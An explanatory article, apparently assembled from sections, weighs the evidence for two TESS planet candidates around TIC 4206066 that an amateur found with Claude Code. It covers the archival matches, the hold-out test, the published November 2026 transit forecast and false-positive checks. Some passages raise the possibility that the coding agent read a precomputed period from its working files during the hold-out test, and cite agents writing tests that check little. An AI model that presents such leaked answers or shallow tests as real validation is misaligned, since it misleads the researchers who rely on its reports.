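The problem extends beyond amateurs' candidates. *Te Han CV* lists 2025 press coverage of a journal paper by UC Irvine astronomers, with headlines reporting that hundreds of planets found by TESS may be larger than previously thought.

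Astronomers can sometimes separate the light of two stars even within one pixel. Tripp did this for GJ 774, whose stars are 17.6 arcseconds apart, by modelling how each star's light spreads over the surrounding pixels and fitting their brightnesses separately. The fainter star dimmed by 109 ± 115 ppm, which is consistent with no dimming and far below the 1,089 ppm that a planet there would cause. That favors a smaller planet orbiting the brighter star. But in the 2026 data alone, about 40% of the missing light was at the fainter star's position, and Tripp has no explanation for it. A planet's size can therefore remain a little uncertain even when the companion is known and the analysis is careful. For TIC 4206066, a sharp image from a larger telescope would be a good start because it would show whether the star has a companion that could affect the size estimates.

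### Would it be rocky?

The candidate measured at 1.4 times Earth's width is probably rocky, if that size is right. Among planets with measured masses, most of those less than about 1.6 times as wide as Earth are dense enough to be mainly rock and iron. The heat also suggests rock, because a small planet that receives more than 100 times as much light as Earth tends to lose any thick layer of hydrogen and helium, the lightest gases, which escape most easily.

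Water is harder to exclude. Hot planets can have deep atmospheres of steam. A rocky planet 1.4 times as wide as Earth would weigh roughly 3.5 times as much as Earth, because its own gravity compresses the rock. A planet of the same width that was half water by mass might weigh only about 1.5 times as much as Earth. Both would block the same amount of light, so astronomers would need to measure the mass to tell them apart.

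Even a measured mass may not show what a planet is made of. *Searching for hot water world candidates with CHEOPS* (2026) combines transits seen by TESS and the European space telescope CHEOPS with measurements from three spectrographs, but it still examines two possible atmospheres for the planet TOI-2211 b, one mostly hydrogen and helium and the other rich in water.

Astronomers can study the heat from a few planets of this size directly. The James Webb Space Telescope has observed TOI-561 b, which is also about 1.4 times as wide as Earth, as it passed behind its star, according to the NASA Exoplanet Archive's *2025 Exoplanet Archive News* (2025). The light that disappears then is the planet's own, so its spectrum contains information about the day side's temperature and possibly its atmosphere. TOI-561 b has an even shorter year than the 3.18-day candidate, which makes it hotter and easier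 to observe this way.

The argument that the 3.18-day candidate is rocky also depends on its radius being right. If the star had an unseen, equally bright companion in the same pixel, the candidate's radius would be 2.0 times Earth's. Planets of that size more often have a thick layer of gas or a lot of water, so the candidate could be closer to a small Neptune than a large Earth.

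## How well do the archival tests support the two signals?

The older TESS data are good evidence that the 3.18-day dips are real, but the evidence for the 11.13-day dips is much weaker. After Rabtsevych found the 3.18-day pattern in Sector 98, he pulled the star's measurements from 2020 and 2018. According to Wright, the same dips appeared in both years at the same interval. Rabtsevych then used Claude Code to run 74 tests that tried to disprove that a planet caused the dips. Wright describes only one of these tests, and it is weaker evidence than it sounds. The press reports mention no tests of the 11.13-day pattern, and its period is somewhat suspicious.

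### The dips in 2018 and 2020

A match in older data can be convincing even if the dips are fairly weak, because there are far fewer chances for noise to be mistaken for a planet. The blind search had about 50,000 such chances per star. Once Rabtsevych knew the period, he only had to try five values close to 3.18 days, with 38 positions each, for a total of 190 chances.

| Signal-to-noise ratio in one older year | Odds that noise would match, for one star | Lucky matches expected among 100 stars |
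|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 1 in 4 | 23 |
| 4 | about 1 in 170 | 0.6 |
| 5 | about 1 in 18,000 | less than 0.01 |

Wright doesn't give the ratio for either year. If it was 4 in both, the odds of two chance matches for one star would be about 1 in 28,000, and noise would no longer be a serious explanation. If it was only 3 in both, the odds would be about 1 in 19.

The strength of the archival tests also depends on how many other stars Rabtsevych looked up in the older data, which the coverage doesn't mention. If he tried 100 stars that had only noise, there would be a 45% chance of at least one lucky match at a ratio of 4 in a single older year. The chance that any of them matched in both years would be under 1%, so the second older year makes the evidence much stronger.

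The depth of the older dips would also be useful, because those data played no part in the choice of star. Rabtsevych chose the star because it looked good in Sector 98, and a star is more likely to look good when noise deepens its dips. At GJ 774, for example, Tripp measured a depth of 365 ppm over all eight sectors but only 304 ± 43 ppm in the 2026 data, which Tripp had not used to select the star. The difference is in the expected direction, though noise could account for it. If the dips at TIC 4206066 were shallower by the same proportion, the planet would be 1.28 times as wide as Earth instead of 1.4.

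Recurrence also makes a spacecraft fault unlikely. TESS fires its thrusters every few days, which can disturb the measurements, but there is no reason to expect those disturbances to recur exactly every 3.18 days for seven years.

### The hold-out test

Wright describes only one test, a hold-out test in which Rabtsevych gave Claude Code two of the three data sets and asked it to predict when the star would dim in the third. Wright reports that the predictions were correct "in all three cases", presumably meaning that each data set was held out once. He doesn't say how close a prediction had to be to count as correct, but we can estimate a reasonable margin.

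Single dips are probably too faint to time. At the illustrative values used before, a 200 ppm depth and 150 ppm hourly noise, one two-hour dip has a signal-to-noise ratio of 1.9. Halving the noise only raises it to 3.8. In *Transit Timing Variations in TESS*, Nabbie, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured transit times in systems where TESS had seen more than one planet. When a planet's signal-to-noise ratio per transit was below 5, they combined all its transits in a sector into a single time. That method gives only three times for TIC 4206066, one for each data set. Nabbie and colleagues required at least four sectors for planets this faint, so they would have excluded this star.

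Suppose each of the three times is uncertain by 15 minutes. This is an assumption, and the errors below grow or shrink in proportion to it. Wright gives only the years of the older data, but if TESS took them at about the same time of year as Sector 98, the 2018 and 2020 dips are about 230 orbits apart. Another 570 orbits or so separate 2020 from Sector 98. The prediction for Sector 98 is then

2020 time + (570 / 230) × (2020 time − 2018 time)

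The difference between the two older times is uncertain by 15 × √2, or 21 minutes. Spread over 230 orbits, that makes the period uncertain by 5.5 seconds, which adds up to 53 minutes after another 570 orbits. The full error is a little larger because the 2020 time appears twice in the formula, so any mistake in it counts 3.48 times, while a mistake in the 2018 time counts 2.48 times:

15 × √(3.48² + 2.48²) ≈ 64 minutes

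If the hidden data contained only noise, the best-looking dip could fall anywhere in the 76-hour orbit, and it would land within an hour of the prediction about 3% of the time. Three independent matches would happen by chance only about once in 56,000 tries.

But the three predictions are not independent. An ephemeris has two unknowns, a starting time and a period, and any two measured times will fit some ephemeris perfectly. Only the remaining time tests anything, and it makes no difference which one Rabtsevych hides. If the three times fail to line up, all three predictions miss, by amounts in a fixed proportion:

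| Hidden data | Orbits between the other two data sets | Error of the prediction | Size of the same mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sector 98 | 230 | 64 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 2018 | 570 | 22 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 2020 | 800 | 12 minutes | 17 minutes |

"Correct in all three cases" amounts to one successful check. With a window of one hour either side of the predicted time, the check would succeed by chance about 1 time in 38. That figure slightly overstates the strength of the evidence, because the prediction has a 64-minute uncertainty and a real planet would miss the window more than a third of the time. To catch a real planet 95% of the time, the window must extend a little over two hours either side, which raises the probability of a chance success to about 1 in 18.

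This still counts against causes that don't repeat on a fixed schedule for years. Dark spots on a rotating star can produce a regular pattern for a month, but they fade and new ones form elsewhere, so they would be unlikely to stay on schedule for seven years. An eclipsing binary would repeat as regularly as a planet, so the test can't distinguish between the two.

### Was the hidden data really hidden?

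By the time of the hold-out test, Rabtsevych had already seen the dips in all three data sets. He may also have had a precise period fitted to all three. A coding agent can read the files in its working folder, so if that period was in one of those files, Claude Code could have used it without anyone intending to cheat.

To predict the hidden dips, the agent needs the exact number of orbits between the two data sets it can see. The published period of 3.18 days isn't precise enough, because it could be off by 7 minutes from rounding alone, which adds up to more than a day over 230 orbits. The agent would need a more precise period from the dips within each sector.

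With 15-minute timing errors and eight dips per sector, two sectors together give the period to within about 5 minutes. Miscounting by one orbit over a gap of 230 orbits would change the calculated period by 20 minutes, so the agent could probably get that count right. The change would be only 8 minutes over 570 orbits and less than 6 over 800. Over these longer gaps, several counts would fit the visible data, and a wrong one would put the predicted dips most of a day or more away from the real ones. Yet the predictions were correct for all three combinations.

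The agent may have counted the orbits correctly in every case because the times are more precise than 15 minutes. With a precision of 5 minutes, it could usually do this. It may instead have had the answer from the full data. The agent's code and the list of files it could read would show which happened.

A cleaner test uses data that nobody had looked at when the prediction was made. Tripp's 2026 data met that standard, and so would new measurements that match the times Rabtsevych published for November.

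### What about the other 73 tests?

PCWPlus also gives the total of 74 tests and mentions only the hidden-data test, so neither article describes the other 73. Wright also doesn't say how many tests the signal passed.

We can learn little from the number of tests alone. The tests presumably all used the same three data sets, which contain about 25 dips in total. If ten of them repeated the analysis with slightly different flattening windows, they would be closer to one independent test than to ten. A test that an eclipsing binary would also pass can't help distinguish a planet from a binary.

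Passing all 74 tests would be a little odd. If the tests were independent and each had a 5% chance of wrongly failing a real planet, a real planet would fail about four of them on average and pass them all only 2% of the time. A published list with a few failures, each explained, would be more convincing than 74 passes.

Coding agents can also write many tests that check little. For *Test and verification technique effectiveness with GPT-6 Astra*, Luu gave agents the written standard for a file-compression format and had them write a program for it. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, wrote many worthless tests when Luu let them choose the tests. When they were told to try random inputs, they generated many that exercised the same few parts of the program. Agents running the newer GPT-6 Astra tested in a more structured way and found real bugs.

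In Luu's results, letting the older model choose its own tests was still one of the better approaches, because asking for a specific technique mostly made the programs worse. So poor tests don't imply that Rabtsevych's analysis is poor. But Luu could judge the programs with separate tests that the agents never saw, and only new observations can provide a similar check for TIC 4206066.

One of the most informative tests would check whether the target star or a neighbor dimmed. The volunteer project Wanderers does this with TESS images, after automated checks for pulsing stars, eclipsing binaries and faults in the data. Rabtsevych may well have run a similar test, but neither article mentions one.

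### Can Claude Code check its own work?

Claude Code helped search for the signal and then ran the tests on it. If it made an error during the search, such as misreading how a data file records time, it could easily repeat the error in the tests, and their results would still agree with the search.

But AI models can find mistakes in AI-assisted work. *Claude and I Found a Dwarf Planet Candidate* (Wolk, 2026) describes a search for distant objects in images from the Rubin Observatory in Chile. For a week, Wolk and Claude could not find their object in older surveys. Then Anthropic released a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, which found a bug in the orbit code. After the bug was fixed, they found the object in 13 archival images from 2013 to 2019.

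That bug was noticeable because an object that bright should have shown up in older images. A mistake that creates or strengthens a signal is harder to notice than one that hides it, and Rabtsevych had less reason to look for a bug because his archival checks gave the result he was hoping for.

Dividing the work between agents helps somewhat. According to 凤凰网, Kevin Bond's program for the Kepler data used one agent to pick out suspicious signals and another to examine them more closely.

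Rabtsevych answers this kind of criticism by saying that he compared the models' results and decided himself which tests to run and which results were strong enough. But he also "chose what to keep", and if he made those choices after seeing the results, he could have unintentionally favored the tests that went well. Writing down the tests and passing scores in advance would have prevented this.

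### The 11.13-day signal

Rabtsevych considers the evidence for the 11.13-day signal less convincing. One good reason is that the three data sets together contain only about seven of its dips, compared with about 25 for the 3.18-day signal. Wright doesn't say whether the 11.13-day dips appear in the 2018 and 2020 data or whether Rabtsevych tried to predict them.

The period is the other problem. Its ratio to the first period is between 3.493 and 3.507 once we allow for rounding, so the signal could be made of leftover 3.18-day dips. We can calculate how strong such a false signal would be. If the ratio of the periods is p/q in lowest terms, a leftover dip turns up in only one of every q cycles, which makes the average dip q times shallower. The number of cycles changes as well, and the two effects combine to give

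false signal-to-noise = original signal-to-noise / √(p × q)

For 7/2, the false signal has 27% of the original strength. With the lower noise of 75 ppm per hour, the 3.18-day signal would reach 18.5 over three sectors and the false signal would reach 4.9, which is about what someone might call "less convincing". With the higher noise of 150 ppm, the false signal would reach only 2.5 and probably go unnoticed.

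The same formula also gives an argument against this explanation. Leftover dips should produce stronger false signals at other periods:

| Trial period | Ratio to 3.18 days | Strength compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| 6.36 days | 2/1 | 71% |
| 9.54 days | 3/1 | 58% |
| 4.77 days | 3/2 | 41% |
| 7.95 days | 5/2 | 32% |
| 11.13 days | 7/2 | 27% |

A program may discard whole-number multiples as duplicates, but 4.77 and 7.95 days would still come out ahead of 11.13.

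Gaps in the data could change that order. TESS pauses near the middle of a sector to send data to Earth. If the middle one of three dips expected 11.13 days apart falls in the pause, the program can detect only the outer two, which are 22.26 days apart. That is exactly seven orbits of the 3.18-day candidate, so both dips could come from that candidate at their full depth.

Real planets can have this ratio too. Nabbie and colleagues found that TESS planets with measurable changes in their transit times are especially common near 2 to 1, while those found by Kepler cluster near 3 to 2. Planets can settle into such ratios as they migrate through the gas around a young star. There is no similar reason to expect 7 to 2, but with enough pairs of planets, some will have it by coincidence. The wide gap between the orbits doesn't count against the candidates either, and could contain another planet.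 In the TOI-4504 system, changes of nearly two days in one planet's transit times led astronomers to a giant planet between the two that TESS had detected.

The ratio is a reason to suspect that the tools left the 3.18-day dips in and mistook them for a new signal. Suppose we put the chance of that at 1 in 20 before seeing the ratio. Leftover dips would usually give a whole or half-number ratio, while an unrelated signal would come this close to one only about 3% of the time, so the chance rises to about 60%. The 1 in 20 is a guess, but the calculation shows that even someone who mostly trusts the tools should want this checked.

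### How to settle it

Rabtsevych can easily test the 11.13-day signal by masking the 3.18-day dips and searching again. If the signal disappears, it probably came from remnants of those dips. Nabbie and colleagues cut out the data within 0.75 transit durations of each known transit's midpoint before they flatten a light curve. For two-hour dips every 3.18 days, this removes three hours out of every 76, or 4% of the data.

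Masking the 3.18-day dips could also remove some real 11.13-day dips, so Rabtsevych should check where the 11.13-day dips fall. If the longer period is exactly 3.5 times the shorter one and an 11.13-day dip coincides with a 3.18-day dip, the next 11.13-day dip falls halfway between two 3.18-day dips, 38 hours from either, where leftovers from the 3.18-day signal can't appear. The 11.13-day signal is false if these halfway dips are missing, but if they are as deep as the others, something other than the source of the 3.18-day dips is dimming the star.

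Removing known transits can also make a real planet easier to detect. SciTechDaily reported that astronomers found Kepler-150 f, which takes 637 days to orbit its star, only after modelling and subtracting the transits of the star's known planets.

Transit times from all three data sets would provide another test. If the dips in each can be timed to 15 minutes and the orbits counted correctly, seven years of data would give the ratio of the periods to about one part in 100,000. Leftover dips would have a ratio of 3.5000, because both signals would come from the same underlying period. The ratio for two real planets would almost certainly differ from that by the third or fourth decimal place, so a ratio of 3.4970, for example, would rule out simple leftovers.

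The planets' pull on each other probably won't help test the two signals. It changes transit times most when the periods are close to a ratio such as 2 to 1 or 3 to 2. Nabbie and colleagues measured shifts of only about 2 and 6 minutes for two neighboring planets of HD 108236, whose periods are much closer together than those of the two candidates. Shifts that small would be undetectable with a 15-minute timing error, so perfectly regular 3.18-day dips wouldn't be evidence against a planet at 11.13 days.

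## What did Rabtsevych predict for November 2026, and what did TESS observe?

Rabtsevych predicted that TIC 4206066 would dim on a fixed schedule between 31 October and 26 November 2026, and he published the times before TESS started observing. As of 5 December 2026, no result is public. The data from those weeks will probably be released by late December, so the lack of a result isn't evidence against the prediction.

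### What MIT approved

NASA had planned TESS's Sector 110 observations more than a year before Rabtsevych's search, so he did not prompt them. *D.3C(S) TESS General Investigator* (2025), NASA's guide for scientists who want to propose observations, is dated 10 July 2025 and lists Sector 110 with the same start and end dates. The final pointing in MIT's *Observation Sector 110* differs from the one in the guide by about 25 arcseconds, a little more than one pixel. This shift hardly affects which stars the four cameras observe, because together they see a strip of sky 24 degrees wide and 96 degrees long.

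Rabtsevych got a two-minute slot for one star. MIT sets aside up to 500 such slots per sector for requests outside the regular programs, and calls the chosen stars Director's Discretionary Targets. His request is number 100 on the list. Anyone can apply at any time by emailing two completed templates. The mission's lead scientist, the operations team, and an expert picked by the lead scientist review each request, and MIT checks that the star will land on a detector.

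Reviewers do assess whether the star deserves a slot, but slots are fairly plentiful. NASA's guide gives roughly another 8,000 per sector to scientists who apply through its regular program. One earlier discretionary program covered 14,838 stars, so the reviewers are very unlikely to have examined each one. A request for a single star may get a closer look, but approval is still very weak evidence that the planet exists.

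So Coirault was wrong to describe the approval as an observing slot that NASA devoted to Rabtsevych. Wright is otherwise careful on this point, but he wrote that Rabtsevych asked for TESS to "be positioned" to observe the star, which makes it sound as if someone had to steer the telescope toward it.

The seven requests after his on MIT's list are all for planet candidates or stars that may have planets, and each covers one or two stars. None of the seven numbered just before his is for a planet candidate. Rabtsevych told Wright that many people had started searching TESS data since his post on X. The list is consistent with that, though it names the applicants without including their reasons for applying.

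In the list, the request's title calls the star a "nearby K-dwarf", which is an orange star with a surface temperature between roughly 3,900 and 5,300 K. TOI-4405, the smaller of the two stand-in stars used earlier, is well inside that range, and TOI-4069 is just above it. TOI-4405 is therefore probably the better guide. If so, a planet 1.4 times as wide as Earth would cause dips of around 345 ppm, not 190, which would be easier to detect in the November test.

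### What the two-minute measurements add

Without the request, TESS would still have recorded the star in its full images every 200 seconds. A two-hour dip contains 36 of those measurements, or 60 of the two-minute ones. Each two-minute measurement collects less light and is about 29% noisier, so the two sets are almost equally precise when averaged over the whole dip.

Faster measurements could help show the edges of the dip, when the planet is only partly in front of the star, but the edges would be hard to see even with eight dips stacked. For a planet this small, each edge lasts two or three minutes. At an hourly noise of 150 ppm, a single two-minute measurement is uncertain by about 820 ppm, more than twice the expected depth.

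The bigger benefit is the processing. According to NASA, its software turns the two-minute data into a light curve, removes known instrument errors and then searches for transits. For the full images, it only calibrates the pixels, so somebody else has to subtract the background and choose which pixels belong to a star.

NASA's software will therefore search TIC 4206066 without using Claude Code or Rabtsevych's forecast. With dips of 345 ppm, eight transits and the same illustrative noise, the signal-to-noise ratio would be about 9, above the threshold of 7.1 that the Kepler team used. If the depth is only 200 ppm, the ratio falls to 5.3 and the automatic search could miss a real planet. Someone who knows the expected transit times could still look for it.

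### The forecast

Rabtsevych posted the predicted transit times on Zenodo, a public repository for research files, in the week of Wright's article. Zenodo dates each record, so others can check that the forecast came first. Wright links to record 23175179 but doesn't reproduce the times or their uncertainties, so we have to estimate how precise the forecast could be.

The published period of 3.18 days is too rounded for a useful forecast without the older data. The error could reach 13 hours over the roughly 105 orbits between the middle of Sector 98 and the middle of Sector 110.

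Suppose, as before, that the dips in each of the three data sets give one time with an error of 15 minutes. If we count orbits from 2018, these times fall at roughly orbits 0, 230 and 800, and November 2026 is at about 905. These numbers assume that TESS observed the star at the same time of year in 2018 and 2020, which is likely because TESS always points roughly away from the Sun. TESS Science Support Center's *Observing dates* also lists TESS as observing the southern sky, where Sector 110 lies, in the second half of both years.

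The forecast comes from fitting a straight line through the three times and extending it. Its error is

15 × √(1/3 + 562² / 339,000) ≈ 17 minutes

The 562 is the difference between November's orbit number and the average of the three orbit numbers, and 339,000 is the sum of the squared differences between those three numbers and their average. The error is small because the line spans 800 orbits and is extended by only 105 more. In the earlier hold-out test, predicting Sector 98 from the two older data sets gave an error of 64 minutes.

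The measured times of the new dips will also have some error. If that error is also 15 minutes, the forecast and observed times should differ by less than about 45 minutes in 95% of cases. In data containing only noise, the best-looking dip would be that close to the forecast time only about once in 50 tries.

### Why publish it first?

This test is much better than another look at the 2018 data. Rabtsevych had chosen the star, the period and the times by October, so he can't switch to a better-looking star if this one fails. A coding agent also couldn't have found the answer in a file on his computer, because the measurements didn't exist yet.

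This also makes weak signals more convincing. In an older data set, noise had roughly a 1 in 4 chance of producing a signal-to-noise ratio of 3. The 45-minute margin allows only about two separate tries instead of 190, which cuts that chance to about 1 in 370.

Tripp ran a similar test at GJ 774, but Rabtsevych also published the times before the observation. He promised on X to report a failure: "If it doesn't, I'll post that too."

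The forecast would be even stronger with a stated rule for success, but Wright doesn't mention one. If the dips come 90 minutes late, Rabtsevych could allow a generous margin and count that as a success. A critic could disagree, and both would be making up the rule afterwards. The allowed timing error and the minimum depth should be recorded before anyone looks at the data.

### How many dips should there be?

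Sector 110 lasts 26 days, enough for eight dips at 3.18-day intervals, or nine if the first comes within about half a day of the start. There will probably be gaps, because TESS now stops observing about every seven days to send its data to Earth, and it sometimes loses data for other reasons. The TESS Science Support Center's *Condensed TESS Data Release Notes* describes an interruption in communications in Sector 4 that switched the instrument off for 2.7 days. In Sector 3, engineers' experiments with the pointing system left only 20.4 days of useful data. That much data from Sector 110 would include six or seven dips.

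Losing two dips isn't a disaster. With six instead of eight, the signal-to-noise ratio would fall from 9.2 to 8.0.

Gaps in the data matter much more for the 11.13-day signal, which should produce only two dips during Sector 110, or three if the first comes early enough. Wright describes the posted times as belonging to a single planet, so there may be no public forecast for the second candidate. The new data could still help test whether leftover 3.18-day dips produced the 11.13-day signal. If the two sets of dips sometimes coincide, at least one 11.13-day dip should fall halfway between two 3.18-day dips during the sector. Rabtsevych can check for that dip if the data at that time are usable.

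According to the release notes, the thruster firings that can disturb the measurements came every 3.125 days in Sector 6, which began in December 2018. That is close to the 3.18 days between dips, so if Rabtsevych's 2018 data came from that sector, a firing could have deepened one or two of the dips. It couldn't have produced all of them, because the firings shift by 79 minutes relative to the dips each cycle. The intervals in the other early sectors were 2.5 or 3 days. Anyone who analyzes the November data should compare the forecast times with the list of firings, which takes a few minutes.

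### What each result would mean

For a planet that blocks 345 ppm, the average depth at the forecast times might come out in one of these ways:

| Depth at the forecast times | Rest of the orbit | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 345 ± 40 ppm | Nothing similar | The dips came on time |
| 0 ± 40 ppm | A clear dip at another time | The signal may be real, but the forecast was wrong |
| 0 ± 40 ppm | Nothing | The predicted signal is absent |
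| 150 ± 150 ppm | Too noisy to search | The test failed to decide anything |

The ± 40 comes from eight dips at an hourly noise of 150 ppm. We'd get the ± 150 with two surviving dips and twice the noise.

Dips at the predicted times would make it very hard to argue that the 3.18-day signal is noise. They wouldn't prove that it is a planet, because an eclipsing binary also produces dips at regular intervals. Their depth should give a less biased estimate of the candidate's size than the Sector 98 data, which Rabtsevych used to choose the star.

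A clear dip at the wrong time would be the most confusing result, and its interpretation would depend on how far off it was. If the dips are an hour or two off, the timing errors may be larger than 15 minutes, or another object may be pulling on whatever causes the dips. A difference of about 14 hours would suggest a miscounted orbit. If the 2018 match was a fluke, the period depends on 2020 and Sector 98 alone, and miscounting by one orbit between them changes the period by 8 minutes, which adds up to 14 hours by November. If the dip is off by any other amount, Rabtsevych should treat it as a new find and not as a near success. A two-hour dip could fall in 38 places in the orbit, so noise has about a 5% chance of reaching a signal-to-noise ratio of 3 in one of them.

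If the data are good and show no dips, that would be evidence against the planet. A measured depth of 0 ± 40 ppm would be inconsistent with the expected 345 ppm. A planet can stop transiting if its orbit tilts, but this is rare. It would be more likely that errors in the older data produced the pattern, or that the dips came from a neighboring star. The target star lands on different pixels each time TESS returns, so the software may include a neighbor's light one year and leave it out another.

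Noisy data would leave the question as open as it was in October. A depth of 150 ± 150 ppm is compatible with no planet and nearly compatible with the full 345 ppm. It would be a mistake to report this as "the planet wasn't there", or as a partial success because the average was above zero.

If that happens, more data may come soon. TESS is observing overlapping strips this year, so the full images from Sector 109 or Sector 111 may also include the star. Anyone with the star's coordinates can check this with a free online tool. Sector 111 runs until 22 December, and the same forecast can be extended to cover it.

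### When will we know?

According to the TESS Science Support Center, NASA requires the data from each sector to be in its public archive within two months of the end of observations, and they usually arrive within one. The Sector 110 data should therefore arrive around 26 December 2026, and the deadline is 26 January 2027.

MIT releases the measurements of discretionary targets together with the rest of the sector's data, so Rabtsevych gets no period of exclusive access. Another astronomer could download the light curve on the first day, compare it with the times on Zenodo and publish the result before he does.

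## What else could cause the dips, and what would confirm a planet?

Besides a planet around TIC 4206066, two explanations for the dips are still plausible. They could come from a faint eclipsing binary close to the star on the sky, or from a planet orbiting an unseen companion star. One sharp image and a few spectra would rule out most versions of both. To confirm a planet by measuring its mass, astronomers would need a very precise spectrograph and probably dozens of observations.

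Wright and PCWPlus don't report the result of any standard false-positive test, but we can work out how well each test should perform and what the reported length of the dips implies. The estimates below assume, as before, a star 0.69 times as wide as the Sun, dips of 345 ppm, hourly noise of 150 ppm and about 25 recorded dips.

### Could the star itself be an eclipsing binary?

An eclipsing star probably isn't causing the dips, if they really last two hours. The smallest stars are about as wide as Jupiter, and one that passed fully in front of TIC 4206066 would block about 2% of its light, about 60 times the observed 345 ppm. It could cause a dip that shallow only by grazing the edge of the disc, which would take about half an hour. A grazing eclipse between two equal stars would also last about half an hour.

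The exception is a white dwarf, the collapsed core of a dead star, which is about as wide as Earth. Its transits could have the right length and roughly the right depth. But white dwarfs rarely orbit ordinary stars this closely, and two spectra would be enough to detect this one because it would move TIC 4206066 back and forth at about 70 km per second.

Comparing the depths of odd-numbered and even-numbered dips would help only a little. With 12 or 13 dips of each kind, the difference between the two average depths would be uncertain by about 42 ppm, so the test would reliably detect only a difference of more than a third of the depth and would miss a binary with nearly identical stars.

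Another check is to look for a secondary eclipse, a shallower dip about half an orbit later, when the companion goes behind the star and its light disappears. A small planet gives off and reflects so little light that this dip would be only a few ppm deep. The 25 recorded orbits are enough to detect a dip of about 65 ppm or more. One that deep would be very hard to explain with a planet 1.4 times as wide as Earth.

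Spectra are more decisive than either check. Even a companion with a tenth of the Sun's mass would move the star at 17 km per second, more than 10,000 times as fast as Earth moves the Sun. The European satellite Gaia has measured the velocities of millions of bright stars, and Tripp used its data to exclude eclipsing companions on 4.2-day orbits at GJ 774. Anyone can look up Gaia's entry for TIC 4206066 in a few minutes.

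### A faint binary in the same pixel

A binary unrelated to TIC 4206066 is harder to exclude. If a binary far behind the star loses half its light during each eclipse, it needs to supply only 690 ppm of the combined light to cause a 345 ppm dip. It could be 1,450 times fainter than TIC 4206066, or roughly magnitude 18 if the target is magnitude 10. TESS adds up the light from an area of sky around each bright star, and that area often contains a few objects that faint.

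The shape of the dip helps somewhat in telling a planet from a binary star, because many binaries produce a V-shaped eclipse, while a small planet's transit has a nearly flat floor. If Rabtsevych stacks all 25 dips and averages them in ten-minute steps, each step will be uncertain by about 75 ppm. That is precise enough to recognize a sharp V, but a binary with a flatter eclipse could still be mistaken for a planet.

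A better test is to measure the centre of light, the average position of all the light in the patch of pixels. When a neighbor dims, this point moves slightly away from the neighbor:

shift = depth × distance to the neighbor

For a neighbor one pixel (21 arcseconds) away, the shift is 0.007 arcseconds, about a three-thousandth of a pixel. TESS can detect shifts this small by averaging many images. At best, the shift would have a signal-to-noise ratio of around 16, about the same as the dips. But the shift is smaller for closer neighbors. At 4 arcseconds the ratio falls to 3, and at shorter distances the test is nearly useless.

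In the Wanderers pilot, automated filters reduced 301 isolated dips to 23 that were worth a similar check of the images, and none of the 301 passed every stage.

Astronomers need sharper images to find closer neighbors. One way to get them is speckle imaging, in which software combines thousands of exposures, each too short for the air to blur much. A 3.5-metre telescope can separate stars about 0.06 arcseconds apart this way. At the distance of TIC 4206066, that is about 2 au, compared with 750 au for a TESS pixel. Spectra taken over a few years would usually reveal a companion star inside 2 au, because its gravity would change the target's velocity by kilometres per second.

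Photographic plates from the 1950s or 1970s may also show what is now hidden behind the star, because nearby stars drift across the sky over the decades. Tripp used archival plates this way. At 116 light-years, a star with a typical sideways speed of 30 km per second would have moved about 12 arcseconds in 70 years. That may not be quite enough for a star this bright, because its overexposed image on the plate could cover its current position.

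### A planet around a different star

The dips could also come from a planet that orbits an unseen companion of TIC 4206066. The candidate would still be a planet, but the estimates of its size and temperature would be wrong.

The transit duration also limits how small a companion star hosting the planet could be. If a small red companion, 0.3 times as wide as the Sun, supplied 5% of the light, its planet would have to be about 2.7 times as wide as Earth to cause the dips. But on a circular 3.18-day orbit around such a small star, a transit could last only about 1.3 hours. For two-hour transits, the host has to be at least about 0.6 times as wide as the Sun, or about 0.4 times if the true duration is an hour and a half and somebody rounded it up. Most companion stars are less than about 0.4 times as wide as the Sun.

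The main remaining worry is a near twin of the target star, which would make the planet 2.0 times as wide as Earth instead of 1.4. A twin would be fairly easy to find, because Gaia would normally list it separately if it were more than about an arcsecond away, and speckle imaging would show it much closer in.

When two stars are less than a pixel apart, as in GJ 774, it can be hard to tell which one a planet orbits. Assuming that one of the two is the host, Tripp gets a probability of 59% to 97% that the planet orbits the brighter star, depending on how the light is modelled. Tripp suggests settling it with a ground-based telescope that can measure the two stars separately.

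### Spots and instrument errors

Neither of these looks likely. A dark spot stays on the visible side of a star for up to half a rotation. If TIC 4206066 rotated every 3.18 days, half a rotation would take 38 hours, far longer than a two-hour dip.

Spots and transits can occur together, though, sometimes with similar periods. *TOI-3686* (2026) describes a star that dims by 1.5% every 5.078 days because a planet crosses it. The star also brightens and fades by 1–2% about every 5.55 days, which the paper attributes to starspots. Astronomers can tell the two patterns apart because they drift out of step within weeks and the transits are much sharper. The dips at TIC 4206066 are far shallower, which makes it more important to remove slow variation correctly.

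Instrument errors can make a star look variable. Bad Astronomy's *Astronomers find over ten thousand potential new exoplanets* shows a raw TESS light curve that rises steadily and also swings up and down in a regular wave, both because of detector problems. Flattening the curve removes both patterns and makes the small transit visible.

The best way to guard against an instrument error is to produce the light curve more than once with different software. Vora (2026) ran the data through three independent pipelines in *A 36.34-day Sub-Neptune Candidate Transiting the Nearby K Dwarf TIC 402710280* and got consistent depths. Another check is whether unrelated stars on the same detector dimmed at the same moments. The timing of the dips over seven years already makes an instrument error unlikely at TIC 4206066, if the older matches are as good as Wright describes.

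| Explanation | Tests that would expose it | How likely it looks for the 3.18-day dips |
|---|---|---|
| Binary at the target | Odd and even depths, secondary eclipse, two spectra | Unlikely, because the dips last too long |
| Faint binary nearby | Shift in the centre of light, sharp images, ground telescopes | Still plausible |
| Planet of another star | Sharp images, spectra, Gaia | Still plausible for a near twin, unlikely for a small companion |
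| Spots or other variation | Shape and schedule of the dips | Very unlikely |
| Instrument error | Independent light curves, other stars on the detector | Unlikely |

The third column relies heavily on a duration that press reports gave without an error margin. Rabtsevych would not need a telescope to run the tests that use only TESS data. *ExoVetter and a TESS Exoplanet Transit Search of Kepler Stars* (Cowing, 2026) describes a Python package that produces standard measurements and plots for judging transit signals. Claude Code could easily set up a package like this.

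### How do astronomers validate a planet statistically?

No single test excludes everything, so astronomers add up what is left. For each possible explanation, they estimate how common it is and how well it fits the data, and multiply the two to get a weight. Then

false-positive probability = 1 − (weight of a planet around the target / total weight of all explanations)

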